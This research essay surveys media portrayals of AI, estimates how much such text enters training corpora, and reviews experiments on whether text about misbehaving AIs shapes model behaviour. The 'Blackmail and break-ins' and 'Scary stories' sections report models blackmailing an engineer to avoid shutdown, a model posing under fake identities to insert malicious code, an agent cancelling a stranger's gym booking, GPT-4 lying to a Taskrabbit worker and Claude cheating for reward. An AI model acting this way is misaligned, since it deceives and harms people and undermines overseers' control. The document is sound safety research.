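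The increase started from a low level, as the workers found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, fewer than 3% of the paragraphs. The researchers also counted a fear as present if just one of the three workers marked it. When they tested that rule on a different topic, military uses of AI, it caught every genuine case that any worker had noticed, but about one in five of the cases it counted were wrong. Requiring two votes removed the errors but missed 41% of the genuine cases. Nobody ran the same check on loss of control, so the size of the increase is uncertain. A classifier trained on the newspaper data found a similar rise in Reddit comments from 2010 to 2015, which makes it more believable that there was an increase.

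People can also worry about losing control of machines without assuming much about the machines' motives. One of the paper's examples is a 2009 article about computer scientists debating limits on research because machines were taking over more of society's work, and nothing in it depends on the machines wanting power.

### Coverage since ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage of AI in the six months before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with coverage in the six months after. It uses articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News and the *Times of India*. The number of articles per month rose more than sixfold. The researchers used software to label the kind of situation each sentence about AI described, such as a warning or a risk.

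*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to identify the harms reported in news articles from six countries and sort them into seven types. The media analysis firm Carma scored the tone of coverage in 500 outlets worldwide, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*. *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (Constructive Institute, 2026) scored the tone of articles about companies using AI. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (Nguyen and Wischnewski, 2026) searched for language that attributes a mind to models.

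| Source | Articles | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846, from 2022 and 2023 | Articles that mention danger in a sentence about AI | 38% before ChatGPT, 45% after |
| Allaham and colleagues | 31,252, from 2022 to 2024 | Articles that report a harm from AI | 40% |
| Carma, in Middle East AI News | 12,000, from 2025 | Positive articles | 57% |
| Constructive Institute | 498 on Danish companies, from 2025 | Positive articles | 47% |
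| Nguyen and Wischnewski | 1,631 on language models, from 2022 to 2024 | Articles in which a model thinks or feels | 9% |

The figures are compatible, because an article can welcome a new product and also mention that criminals might use it. They suggest that the press became more worried after ChatGPT, but not mostly hostile.

Ryazanov and colleagues also read 400 of the sentences that mentioned danger, and two people coded them separately. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of those from before the launch and about two-thirds of those from after it. These shares describe only sentences that were already about danger. Much of the increase came from fraud, cheating and abuse, in which a person uses AI to harm someone. Vague threats, with no stated way for AI to do harm, roughly doubled to nearly 30% of the danger sentences.

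In the United States, Allaham and colleagues also found more coverage of harm by people than of harm by machines. Among articles that reported harms, 37.3% covered economic, social or environmental damage, 31.1% covered deliberate misuse, and only 20.0% covered failures of the AI system itself. That last category includes both chatbots with weak safeguards, which left-leaning outlets tended to write about, and machines that could wipe out humanity, which right-leaning outlets tended to write about. Stories about a machine acting on its own motives must therefore be a fairly small part of the total.

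Business strongly influences the tone of coverage, although none of these studies reports the overall share of coverage with a business framing. In Carma's sample, chief executives were the most visible commentators and the most consistently positive. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles from three leading American newspapers, all from before ChatGPT. It found that coverage was generally cautious, but more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were those who made or sold it. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* wrote most often about generative AI's effects on society and the economy.

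Coverage also varies by country. *Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI* took Cave and Dihal's scheme of hopes and fears, drawn largely from fiction, and applied it to newspapers. British and American papers tended to emphasise the fears, especially lost jobs and misinformation, while Chinese and Indian papers tended to emphasise growth and national leadership.

In two studies of news coverage, journalists seldom wrote about AI as if it had a mind. Nearly half of the articles about language models in Nguyen and Wischnewski's sample described the models as doing things, but only 144 of the 1,631 described them as thinking or feeling, and some of those were mocking exaggerated claims. Ryazanov and colleagues found that sentences in which AI thinks, knows or speaks fell from 3.2% to 2.3% of the total after ChatGPT's release, probably because journalists were writing about AI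 in more contexts.

In 2025 NBC News reported in a headline that the chatbot Grok "issues apology for antisemitic posts". The Present Age's *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* argues that a chatbot's apology is only text that resembles one, and that reporting it as an apology draws attention away from the company that released the product. By this reasoning, a headline that attributes remorse to a machine is as misleading as one that attributes murderous intent to it.

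### Blackmail and break-ins

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave sixteen models access to a fictional company's email in a series of tests. In the best-known test, the emails showed that an employee was having an affair and was going to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. The blackmail was in the news again in May 2026, when Anthropic suggested that Claude had picked up the behaviour largely from text about evil AIs.

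*Anthropic Thinks Their Chatbot Chooses Evil* (Felton, 2026) gives three different motives. In the headline, Claude chooses evil because fictional AIs do. In the line below it, the model wants to avoid being shut down. Felton later says that the chatbot isn't reasoning at any point and that models seem to be trying to please the user by acting like an AI from fiction. In the terms used for stories, this last explanation describes servility rather than the rebellion in the headline.

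Anthropic's own report, which Felton quotes at length, is more cautiously worded. It says that the model "most likely learned these expectations for AIs" from science fiction, and it measures how often the model misbehaves without saying that the model chose evil. Anthropic had already used the word "evil" when it blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", but it was describing the AIs in the stories, and the headline applied the word to Claude.

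The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) opens like a thriller, with an executive named Kyle who is about to switch off an AI that has found out about his affair. The article calls everything in the scene fictional, but it doesn't explain until much later how far the researchers had set the models up, with a threat of replacement, a goal to pursue and the material for blackmail. It also waits until then to say that the 96% figure is not a real-world rate of blackmail and that Anthropic had not seen the behaviour in actual use. Someone who read only the beginning would learn what Claude did but very little about how unusual the situation was.

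By August 2026 the press was also reporting cases that involved real people. *AI's original sin is written into its training* (Olson, 2026) describes a hacking test that the British government's AI Security Institute gave to an Anthropic model without its usual safeguards against hacking. When ordinary methods failed, the model looked up the volunteers who maintained a real software project on GitHub and posed as developers under fake identities to win their trust, so that it could insert malicious code. The institute noticed and stopped the test. It wrote in its incident report that the deception had "emerged as a byproduct" of the attempt to complete a hard task.

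Olson's explanation is close to the institute's, although "original sin" sounds like a flaw of character. She blames reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, because it can teach a model to get the reward by cheating. Her other example is an Australian who asked an agent running on Claude to get him into a popular gym class. The agent exploited a weakness in the gym's booking system, and later cancelled the reservation of the person at the top of a waiting list so that the user moved up from fourth place to third. The agent was trying to please its user, and the machine in her earlier example was trying to finish its challenge, so neither was rebelling.

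### Scary stories and real incidents

The science writer Amanda Gefter argues in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that stories in which AI wants to survive, grab resources and manipulate people reveal more about us than about language models. Her main example is a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on two television programmes and in a newspaper. OpenAI's model GPT-4 could not solve a captcha, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out robots. In Harari's version, the model asked a worker on Taskrabbit, a site for hiring people, to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. The audience gasped when Harari told this story on *The Daily Show*.

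Gefter calls Harari's story "wildly misleading". Scientia Mag's *The Psychology Behind Our AI Horror Stories* explains that the researchers had told GPT-4 to use Taskrabbit and given it a fake identity and a credit card. Harari had presented a test arranged by people as the machine's own plan. But OpenAI's account of the test supports part of his version. When the researchers had the model reason aloud, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse.

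Crooked Timber's *Half-Baked Thoughts On Whether We Should Fear AI* (2023) had gone further than Gefter's criticism of the set-up, arguing that GPT-4 never tried to fool anyone. According to the essay, GPT-4 generated half of a story about an AI that fools someone, while the researchers narrated and the worker unknowingly supplied some of the dialogue. The essay considers the obvious objection that an AI that plays a world-conquering villain perfectly to the end has conquered the world. It answers that this assumes imitation could succeed for that long without becoming the real thing.

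The Next Web makes a more modest reply that doesn't depend on conquest. Kyle receives the same threat whether it comes from a wish to survive or from a statistical pattern that resembles one. The gym case is stronger because it has a real victim, who lost a reservation regardless of whether Claude wanted anything.

The British test also weakens the comparison with Taskrabbit, because people gave GPT-4 its fake identity, while the Anthropic model invented its own identities and used them on real volunteers. An accurate report still has to mention that people had removed the model's safeguards and set the challenge. Gefter's criticism of how Harari told his story still holds, but it doesn't justify ignoring incidents like this.

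The cause matters to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. If models copy villains from fiction, developers might change the training text. If training rewards cheating, as Olson argues, they would have to change the rewards. A headline about a machine choosing evil doesn't help them do either. Reporters can describe what a model did, what its testers told it and who was harmed before anyone knows why it happened. Allaham and colleagues point out that journalists, unlike a company's own researchers, are independent enough to publish findings that conflict with the company's goals. The blackmail results came from Claude's developer, while the public learned of the gym booking from the man who had asked for it, who wrote a blog post, since deleted, and gave an interview.

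## How much of this reaches training text

In one corpus of 500 billion tokens, about 9% of the text comes from documents that match a keyword filter for AI, robots and related subjects. Most of those documents probably don't describe a machine turning on people, but nobody has counted how many do. To know what a century of robot stories contributes to a language model, we would need that count, and we would need to know whether the corpus contains the stories themselves or other people's writing about them.

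### Four kinds of text

Machines with motives appear in four kinds of training text: fiction, writing about fiction, news, and technical writing on AI risk. The technical writing, in research papers and blog posts, describes how and why a future system might deceive its developers or resist shutdown.

A novel can describe a machine's reasoning over hundreds of pages, while a plot summary may mention in one sentence that the computer kills the crew. Papers on AI risk have no characters, but they discuss the kind of system that is trained on them, and their authors usually mean their claims literally.

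The share of each kind depends largely on where developers get their text. They used to combine named collections such as Wikipedia and BookCorpus, a set of about seven thousand novels, many of them romance and fantasy. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers now need trillions of tokens and take most of them from web crawls, in which software follows links and saves the pages it finds. Additions such as Wikipedia are small by comparison.

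Some developers have also used large collections of books. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) cites the journalist Alex Reisner's finding that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction. That is more than 50,000 books, but the figure doesn't show how many were science fiction.

### Copyright, blocked crawlers and filters

*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) cites copyright holders' takedown notices against datasets such as the Pile as one reason for building a corpus only from public domain and openly licensed text. Such a corpus can include *Frankenstein*, "The Bell-Tower" and the 1923 translation of *R.U.R.*, but not the script of *The Terminator*. It can include Wikipedia's plot summary of the film, which is openly licensed. Recent films would therefore appear in it almost entirely through writing about them.

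Websites have also begun to refuse AI crawlers. More than 28% of the most important and actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used web corpus, became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024, according to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). By July 2025, more than a million customers of the internet company Cloudflare had chosen to block AI crawlers. A newspaper that sells subscriptions probably has more reason to block them than a hobbyist film reviewer does, so blocking may reduce the share of news more than the share of fan writing. Older crawls still contain pages saved before the blocks.

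Developers then discard most of the crawl. Wettig and colleagues started one set of experiments with 1.6 trillion tokens and had 200 billion left after removing duplicates and poor-quality pages. Removing duplicates favours commentary over the work itself, because it may reduce fifty copies of a film's script to one but keeps fifty different reviews of the film.

Some developers also keep only the pages that score well for educational value. Wettig and colleagues found that the pages selected by one popular filter of this type resemble a data mix that was tuned for an exam-style test and contains extra science, history and academic writing. The filter probably raises the share of technical writing on AI risk and lowers the share of fan pages.

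### Which stories models know

A famous film probably adds much more text to training data through commentary than through its script, but scripts are included too. Beguš (2023, *Experimental narratives*) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to fill in a character's hidden name in short passages. Their answers suggest that they had memorized every film and television script in the test, including *Metropolis*, *2001*, *The Terminator*, *Her* and *Ex Machina*.

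The method comes from *Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023), which used 100 passages from each of 571 works of fiction, with one name removed from each passage. The passages contain no other names, so they give almost no clue to the answer. One of the researchers tried the test and got every question wrong. GPT-4 supplied the right name for 65% of the passages from *Frankenstein*. It averaged about 24% for science fiction and fantasy, about the same as for classics from before 1923, but only about 3% for romances, mysteries and general bestsellers.

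Twelve of the twenty in-copyright books that GPT-4 had memorized best were science fiction or fantasy. But the twelve include *Harry Potter*, *The Hunger Games* and *The Lord of the Rings*, which have no thinking computers, so a corpus can contain a lot of science fiction and fantasy but few stories about robots.

GPT-4 also tended to know a book better if exact phrases from it turned up more often in web searches. For Google results, the rank correlation was 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later ones, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Chang and colleagues suspect that a book's popularity explains both how well GPT-4 knows it and how often its phrases appear online. If so, web text over-represents well-known stories, much as Asimov's memory of the 1920s did, and the quieter robots of the magazines make up a smaller share of web text than they did of the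 genre.

### What the 9.30% figure measures

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) wanted to compare models trained with and without discussion of AI. To remove that discussion, they wrote a blocklist by hand and ran it over 500 billion tokens of web text. It flagged 9.30%, or about 46.5 billion tokens. In their smaller midtraining corpus, it flagged 7.88%.

The list has 685 terms:

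| Type of term | Number | Examples | Enough to flag a document? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named fictional machines | 32 | HAL 9000, Skynet, GLaDOS | Yes |
| General AI vocabulary | 151 | LLM, RLHF, transformer | Yes |
| AI companies and safety organisations | 38 | OpenAI, Anthropic, MIRI | Yes |
| Intelligent entities | 128 | AI, robot, autonomous system | Only with a negative or risk word |
| Negative and risk words | 336 | kills, deceives, evil, goals, extinction | Only with an intelligent entity |

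The filter flags a whole document even if only one sentence in it is about AI. When the filter requires two terms, they can be unrelated and appear anywhere in the text. A page that recommends a robot vacuum cleaner and warns of a dangerous staircase would be flagged. The name of a fictional machine is enough without a negative word, so the filter also flags a page that praises the actor who voiced HAL. "Transformer" is on the list because it names the design behind most language models, but the word also means a piece of electrical equipment.

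Documents were most often flagged because they mentioned an intelligent entity together with a negative word. The next most common reason was general AI vocabulary. The most frequent individual keywords were technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks". Tice and colleagues say that the flagged documents are mainly about science, software, biology and ecology, and military and government matters.

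Two of their examples contain no machine that rebels. One is a news report about a university discussion of military ethics, which mentions a robot that finds landmines. The other is a podcast transcript in which the host advertises a free course on professional networking and the guest then says that humans would always be at war with an equally intelligent species.

The 9.30% figure also depends on a target the researchers set. They labelled 529 documents, of which 230 showed misaligned AI or some other intelligent being in conflict with people. They wanted a list that would catch all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data. They chose to flag too much rather than too little, which made sense for their experiment because leftover stories about evil AI would have spoiled the comparison, but it makes the list a poor way to measure how common such stories are.

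The figure gives at most a rough upper limit. If the list catches nearly all the negative portrayals of AI in this corpus, they make up less than 9.30% of it, and probably much less. But the corpus has 500 billion tokens, so even a tiny share is a lot of text. If one flagged token in a hundred belonged to a story about machine rebellion or a discussion of one, that would be 0.09% of the corpus, or 465 million tokens, about as much text as 3,500 long novels.

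### Well-behaved chatbots

The corpus that Tice and colleagues filtered comes from web pages saved before 2023, so it contains almost nothing about ChatGPT. Since then, people have posted many accounts online of what chatbots told them. Brazilek and Tidmarsh write in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) that the examples in pretraining data "overwhelmingly show aligned chatbots". They think expert discussion is less favourable, because it focuses on how easily users can trick chatbots into breaking their rules. Writing about future superintelligent machines is the gloomiest, since most of it is about what could go wrong.

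Brazilek and Tidmarsh give no count for any of this. Their claim about chatbots is plausible for recent text, because most people who post a chatbot's answer are showing something useful or silly, such as a recipe or a bad poem. It seems to conflict with Tice and colleagues, who describe natural discussion of well-behaved AI as rare in the documents they labelled. Both could be right, because a chatbot that explains how to poach an egg is behaving well even if nobody discusses its behaviour.

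If people rarely comment on AI's good behaviour, a keyword search for writing about AI will find the bad behaviour more easily. Text about AI could then be mostly gloomy even if most text that shows AI at work is harmless. Brazilek and Tidmarsh expect the harmless examples to matter more as long as AI improves gradually. They think that if it improved very suddenly, a model might instead imitate what people have written about superintelligence.

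### What novels add

Novels without robots may also affect how a model portrays an AI. Roland and So trained two versions of BERT, a small language model that Google introduced in 2018 and that learns by guessing hidden words. They trained one on two billion words from Wikipedia, and the other on the same number of words, three-quarters from Wikipedia and one-quarter from novels.

The version with novels in its training data correctly predicted 66% of the hidden words in novels that neither version had been trained on, compared with 54% for the other version. Its average penalty was 1.66 rather than 2.38, which means it typically gave the right word about twice the probability. On Wikipedia articles, it did slightly worse overall but better on words such as "you", "she", "know", "want" and "could".

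Roland and So then looked for the passages that novels had most helped the model predict, taking one passage from each of fifty authors. Every passage had more than one character, and nearly all came from a turning point in the story. In one passage from a romance, a man clenches his jaw and the woman he loves can tell he wants to argue. Roland and So conclude that models learn from fiction how to produce characters with intentions.

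BERT is very small by today's standards, and the experiment did not separate stories about machines from other stories. Still, it suggests that counting only stories about robots would miss part of what fiction contributes. A model could learn how blackmail works from crime novels about people, and then need only pick up from text about AI the idea that an AI is the sort of character who might try it.

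### The stories models write

If rebellion dominated the training text, we might expect models to write about it when asked for a story about an artificial being. Beguš compared 250 stories that American crowdworkers wrote in 2019 with 80 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in 2023. Each continued one of two short prompts in which a human creates an artificial human and then either the creator or someone else falls in love with it.

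Beguš calls the models' stories "overwhelmingly techno-positive". In them, a brilliant inventor in a gleaming city builds a perfect companion, society disapproves, and the story ends with a lesson such as "love knows no boundaries". Only the crowdworkers wrote about violence, loneliness or an obsession with creating life, and one of them wrote about a war with robots. When Beguš asked the crowdworkers what had influenced them, they named *Her* ten times, *Ex Machina* eight times, *Frankenstein* six times and *The Terminator* once.

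These results don't show that the training text portrays AI positively, because the prompts asked for love stories and both models had already been through post-training, which pushes them towards pleasant and uncontroversial answers. Model output can also differ a lot from older fiction. Stories of this type traditionally have a male inventor, and only a tenth of the human writers chose a woman, but GPT-4 did so in 21 of its 40 stories. Beguš suspects that additional training made GPT-4 more egalitarian. The same training could easily have removed murderous robots from its stories.

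Later studies found similar blandness in stories on other subjects. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) examined GPT-4o mini stories that were full of national clichés, and found nostalgia but no drive to conquer or destroy other groups. It doesn't establish whether the training text or the researchers' prompt caused the sameness. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 stories per model with fiction from Project Gutenberg, a library of free ebooks. The models' settings differed consistently from those in human fiction, in ways that varied by model. A story by one model is therefore weak evidence about training text in general.

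Model-written stories may matter more as a source of future training text. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, studied more than 500,000 conversations with ChatGPT and found that over a third involved writing fiction, much of it fan fiction and erotica. A small group of heavy users accounted for most of the fiction, and nobody knows how much they published. But people post such stories online, where crawlers can collect them. If the stories are as gentle as those Beguš collected, later corpora could contain a growing number of stories in which artificial beings never rebel.

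### How to measure it

No published study gives the share of a large training corpus that describes machine rebellion, or the shares that describe machine servility, tragedy and cooperation. No published study shows how writing about AI divides among fiction, commentary, news and technical work either. Outsiders don't know what the training corpora of the newest commercial models contain.

The tools for a decent estimate already exist. Wettig and colleagues sorted a 200-billion-token web corpus into 24 topics and 24 formats, where format means a page's style and purpose. They had a large language model label 80,000 pages and a smaller one label a million, then used those labels to train a much smaller classifier. They ran the classifier over the whole corpus and released the labelled result. The same approach could sort passages about AI by kind of text and by the machine's motive.

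Sermanet and colleagues have tried something similar with motives. They asked a model to state separately how a fictional machine behaved badly and why, and to answer "None" if the machine hadn't behaved badly. The model worked from memory and got Skynet's motive wrong, but a program that labels a corpus can work from the passage itself.

The main difficulty is that rebellion may be rare. If one page in a thousand contains it, a random sample of 10,000 pages would include about ten examples, too few for a reliable estimate. Sampling pages flagged by the blocklist would help. If the blocklist flagged 9.3% of all pages and missed no rebellions, 10,000 flagged pages would include about 108 examples, enough to estimate the share to within about a fifth. Researchers would also have to check some unflagged pages. If they found no rebellions in 10,000 of those, the true rate among unflagged pages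 could still be as high as three in 10,000, so the estimate from flagged pages might miss about a fifth of the total.

People would need to label part of the sample, because motives are hard to agree on. In *CASPER in the Machine*, Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had experts judge how 100 short stories portray their main characters, including whether a reader can tell what the character wants. The experts didn't have to say what the character wanted, which may be harder. Their agreement was 0.56 on Cohen's kappa, well below the 0.86 that the experts on Osawa's team reached.

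The count should cover only the words in the relevant passages, so that a long podcast with one sentence about Skynet isn't counted as a rebellion story. It should record whether the writer takes the rebellion seriously, since many people mention Skynet only to make fun of the idea. It should also allow for repetition, because developers train on some text several times. Running the count on one crawl from before ChatGPT and one from 2026 would test the claim that ordinary chatbots now outnumber the fictional villains. AI companies could run the same count on their own corpora and publish the percentages without releasing the text.

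## Experiments on whether text about AI changes model behaviour

Adding documents about well-behaved AIs to a small language model's training text cut the model's rate of bad choices on a multiple-choice test from 45% to 9%. OpenAI trained a larger model on some of the same documents and then taught it to reason, but found no consistent benefit in conversations or in tasks the model carried out by itself. These are the two most direct tests of self-fulfilling misalignment, the idea that models copy the misbehaving AIs described in their training text. Neither tested science fiction separately from other writing about AI.

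### Where the hypothesis came from

In 2022, an essayist who goes by janus argued that a model trained only to predict text can voice characters with any goals without itself being a character with goals, as a novelist can write both a murderer and a detective. The prompt determines which character appears. Anthropic credits janus, among others, for the ideas behind its "persona selection model", which treats an AI assistant as a character that a language model simulates. In this view, the assistant's behaviour depends largely on the character's traits.

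Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, named the hypothesis in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, writing as TurnTrout (2025). In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner calls the effect "pretty hypothetical" but thinks the mechanism is probably real. He points out that AI systems now misbehave in many of the ways people had predicted online. The predictions may have been right, since an AI with almost any goal could find it useful to avoid shutdown. Researchers may also find only the behaviour they look for, or the models may have learned the behaviour from the predictions.

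Transformer gives two examples of models picking up behaviour from descriptions. In the first, researchers trained a model on statements that a company called Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin, and that Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. In the second, Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona, during training, of a deceptive AI from one of Anthropic's experiments. Anthropic had published transcripts of the experiment, which had probably got into the training data. This is good evidence that text about AI can affect a commercial model, although the text came from a research project rather than a film.

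In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argues that developers started with a very thin description of an assistant, and that models fill in the rest partly from what people say about language models. In a later reply to readers, nostalgebraist calls the existing discussion of AI "extremely lopsided", because people describe in great detail how an AI could harm us but treat its virtues as an afterthought. nostalgebraist recommends describing good AIs just as vividly while continuing to discuss the risks.

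### The argument that post-training matters more

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about AIs that escape human control, so it has an interest in whether such writing does harm. The group's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on how well models behave. Claude mostly acts like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be rather than like the Terminator. It even seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, which most people who write online and most fictional robots care less about. The group also expects companies to spend a growing share of their computing power on training models to solve problems, which would make the models less prone to imitate characters.

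AI Futures Project also discusses a 2025 Anthropic experiment that seems to support the hypothesis. Researchers trained Claude on fake documents, such as Wikipedia articles and blog posts. In one set, Claude constantly cheats to get a high reward, and in the other it never does. The first set made Claude more likely to cheat on a hard task. But any post-training that dealt with the model's behaviour sharply reduced the cheating, although a slight increase remained under one type. The researchers also added the documents after pretraining, which gave them far more influence than the same text would have if scattered through a huge corpus. The group calls anything it writes, including *AI 2027*, "a drop in the ocean".

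Claude's everyday behaviour is weaker evidence than it seems. A reader who commented on the post suggested that a model might fall back on characters from pretraining when it meets a situation far from anything in post-training. Finding a way to copy itself out of its developer's control is a much less familiar situation for an AI than answering questions about tax.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, made a similar objection in the comments on *the void*. He suspects that more writing about AI risk might shift the odds between a model ending up with a good character and a bad one by "a couple bits or so", where each bit doubles the odds, and that post-training has an effect many orders of magnitude stronger. Another commenter replied that post-training works only against characters that misbehave during it, and that many characters, including deceptive ones, would behave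 well throughout.

A formula makes the disagreement clearer. If training worked like updating on evidence, then

odds of the good character after post-training = odds before × (*P*(rewarded answers | good character) ÷ *P*(rewarded answers | bad character))

The starting odds hardly matter if the good character is a million times more likely than the bad one to give the rewarded answers, but when both would give the same answers, the fraction is one and the odds stay where pretraining left them. A third commenter objected that real training may not follow this rule closely. But Hubinger and the critics mainly disagree about how often the two characters would answer differently in post-training.

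### Four models and 4,174 questions

A commenter on Turner's essay, *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, proposed fine-tuning a small model on gloomy documents to see whether it became more misaligned. Someone replied that similar evidence already existed, and that a more interesting test would be "randomly sprinkling doom text into pretraining data mixtures".

Tice and colleagues ran a test of that kind. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text and midtraining another 50 billion. The models differed in what this text contained about AI:

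1. The unfiltered model saw the text as it was.
2. For the filtered model, the keyword blocklist removed most documents about AI, and repeats of other documents made up the lost volume.
3. The third model saw the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which an AI misbehaves, which made up about 1% of the total.
4. The fourth saw the unfiltered text plus the same amount of synthetic documents in which an AI behaves well.

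Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the 4,174 test questions from material about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned but would help an AI that wanted power or survival. In one question, based on *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly substitute its own. The researchers asked each model every question in eight versions, combining four wordings with both orders of the answers.

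The researchers had language models write thousands of documents for each of the 2,671 questions that came from blogs, essays and podcasts. The documents were written as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plot summaries. In each document, an AI faces a choice similar to the one in the question and takes either the good or the bad action, and the text explains why it rejected the alternative. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether a model applies what it has learned to new situations.

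The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. After post-training, the researchers told the models only that they were AI assistants.

| Model | Matching questions, before post-training | Held-out questions, before post-training | Matching questions, after | Held-out questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
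| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |

Before post-training, the good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over fully to the held-out questions. The bad examples raised the rate by six points on the matching questions and not at all on the others. Removing text about AI helped, but much less than adding the good examples. Doing both lowered the rate on matching questions to 4%. After post-training, the filtering made almost no further difference.

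### What the percentages mean

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% was close to chance. The score doesn't mean the model had a settled preference for betraying its developers in nearly half of all situations.

The unfiltered model also had the strongest bias towards choosing an answer because of its position. When every question appears in both orders, this bias pulls the score towards 50%, which would make the unfiltered model look worse than it was. But for most wordings, the models picked the first answer between 40% and 60% of the time. Picking it 60% of the time would raise a score of 31% only to about 35%, so position bias probably explains only part of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models.

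Chance could explain another part. Each of these models cost about $35,000 to train, and there was only one per condition, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary if the same training were repeated. The unfiltered model had also been pretrained in an earlier project.

Training a model on little text about AI doesn't necessarily make it behave well. Before post-training, the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on a test of manipulative, narcissistic and psychopathic traits. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model's answers were closer to random because it had learned little about how an AI should behave.

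The questions have clear answers, at least to a strong model. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when the researchers told it to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when they told it to answer as a misaligned AI would. However, *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) warns against assuming that a model that gives good answers will also behave well when it has tools and can act. It cites an experiment in which standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. The models in the Tice study were too small to handle agentic tasks.

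### Bad examples and better behaviour

Post-training used about two million example conversations, followed by about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. It lowered the unfiltered model's rate on matching questions by only four percentage points and slightly raised the rate of the model with good examples. Telling the models to be "helpful, honest, and harmless" reduced both rates, to 34% for the unfiltered model and 9% for the one with good examples.

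This is a weak reply to the AI Futures Project, which claimed that post-training works when it addresses the relevant behaviour. The safety examples in post-training were mostly about misuse, such as requests for toxic or dangerous material, while the questions were about deception and power-seeking.

OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose post-training data Tice and colleagues reused, chose the misaligned action on 14% of the matching questions, although it wasn't trained on their documents about good AIs. The comparison isn't clean, because OLMo is more capable than their models and its developers also used reinforcement learning. Still, a model of about the same size scored almost as well with ordinary training.

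Oddly, the model with added bad examples ended up behaving badly less often than the unfiltered model, at a rate of 27% against 41%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on many examples of bad behaviour gives a model a clearer representation of it, which makes the behaviour easier for post-training to remove. Other researchers have found something similar with toxic text. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the model's rate had already dropped sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, before post-training began and while the share of bad examples in its training data was unchanged. Tice and colleagues could not explain that drop.

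Bad examples did lasting damage when they came late. The researchers also trained versions that saw the synthetic documents only in midtraining, or only in a short extra stage after it, with about a tenth as much synthetic text. These are the rates on matching questions, where the unfiltered model scored 45% before post-training and 41% after:

| When the examples came | Bad examples, before post-training | Bad examples, after | Good examples, before post-training | Good examples, after |
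|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 51% | 27% | 9% | 12% |
| Midtraining only | 67% | 47% | 6% | 20% |
| Extra stage after midtraining | 74% | 48% | 1% | 14% |

The late versions are the study's best evidence that text about bad AIs can make a model worse even after post-training. But they are less like the science fiction case that worries people, because novels and film reviews are spread throughout pretraining. In the model whose bad examples were also spread throughout pretraining, the harm was small at first and then reversed.

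Tice and colleagues tested whether the good examples would protect a model in later training. They fine-tuned all four models on bad medical, risky financial or reckless extreme-sports advice. This kind of narrow training can make a model behave badly in general, and it did so in all four. The model with good examples recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Harmless training on code and multiple-choice questions barely changed the rates. In an earlier post, Tice and colleagues had reported that harmless training pulled models back towards their behaviour before post-training, but the later paper found no sign of this.

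### Stories about good AIs

The closest thing to a test of fiction is in an appendix to the same paper. The researchers tried two collections of stories in midtraining, both on models with filtered data. The first was 5,219 out-of-copyright works of fiction rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. These works were as long as novels, averaging about 170,000 tokens. The second was 28,872 shorter stories about a virtuous being whose name was a special symbol that the model had no other associations with.

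Both collections did much worse than the synthetic documents written to match the questions, even though the rewritten novels contained more text. Tice and colleagues offer several explanations:

- The matching documents described almost the same situations as the test.
- Those documents were also dense, while a novel spends most of its words on plot, scenery and other characters.
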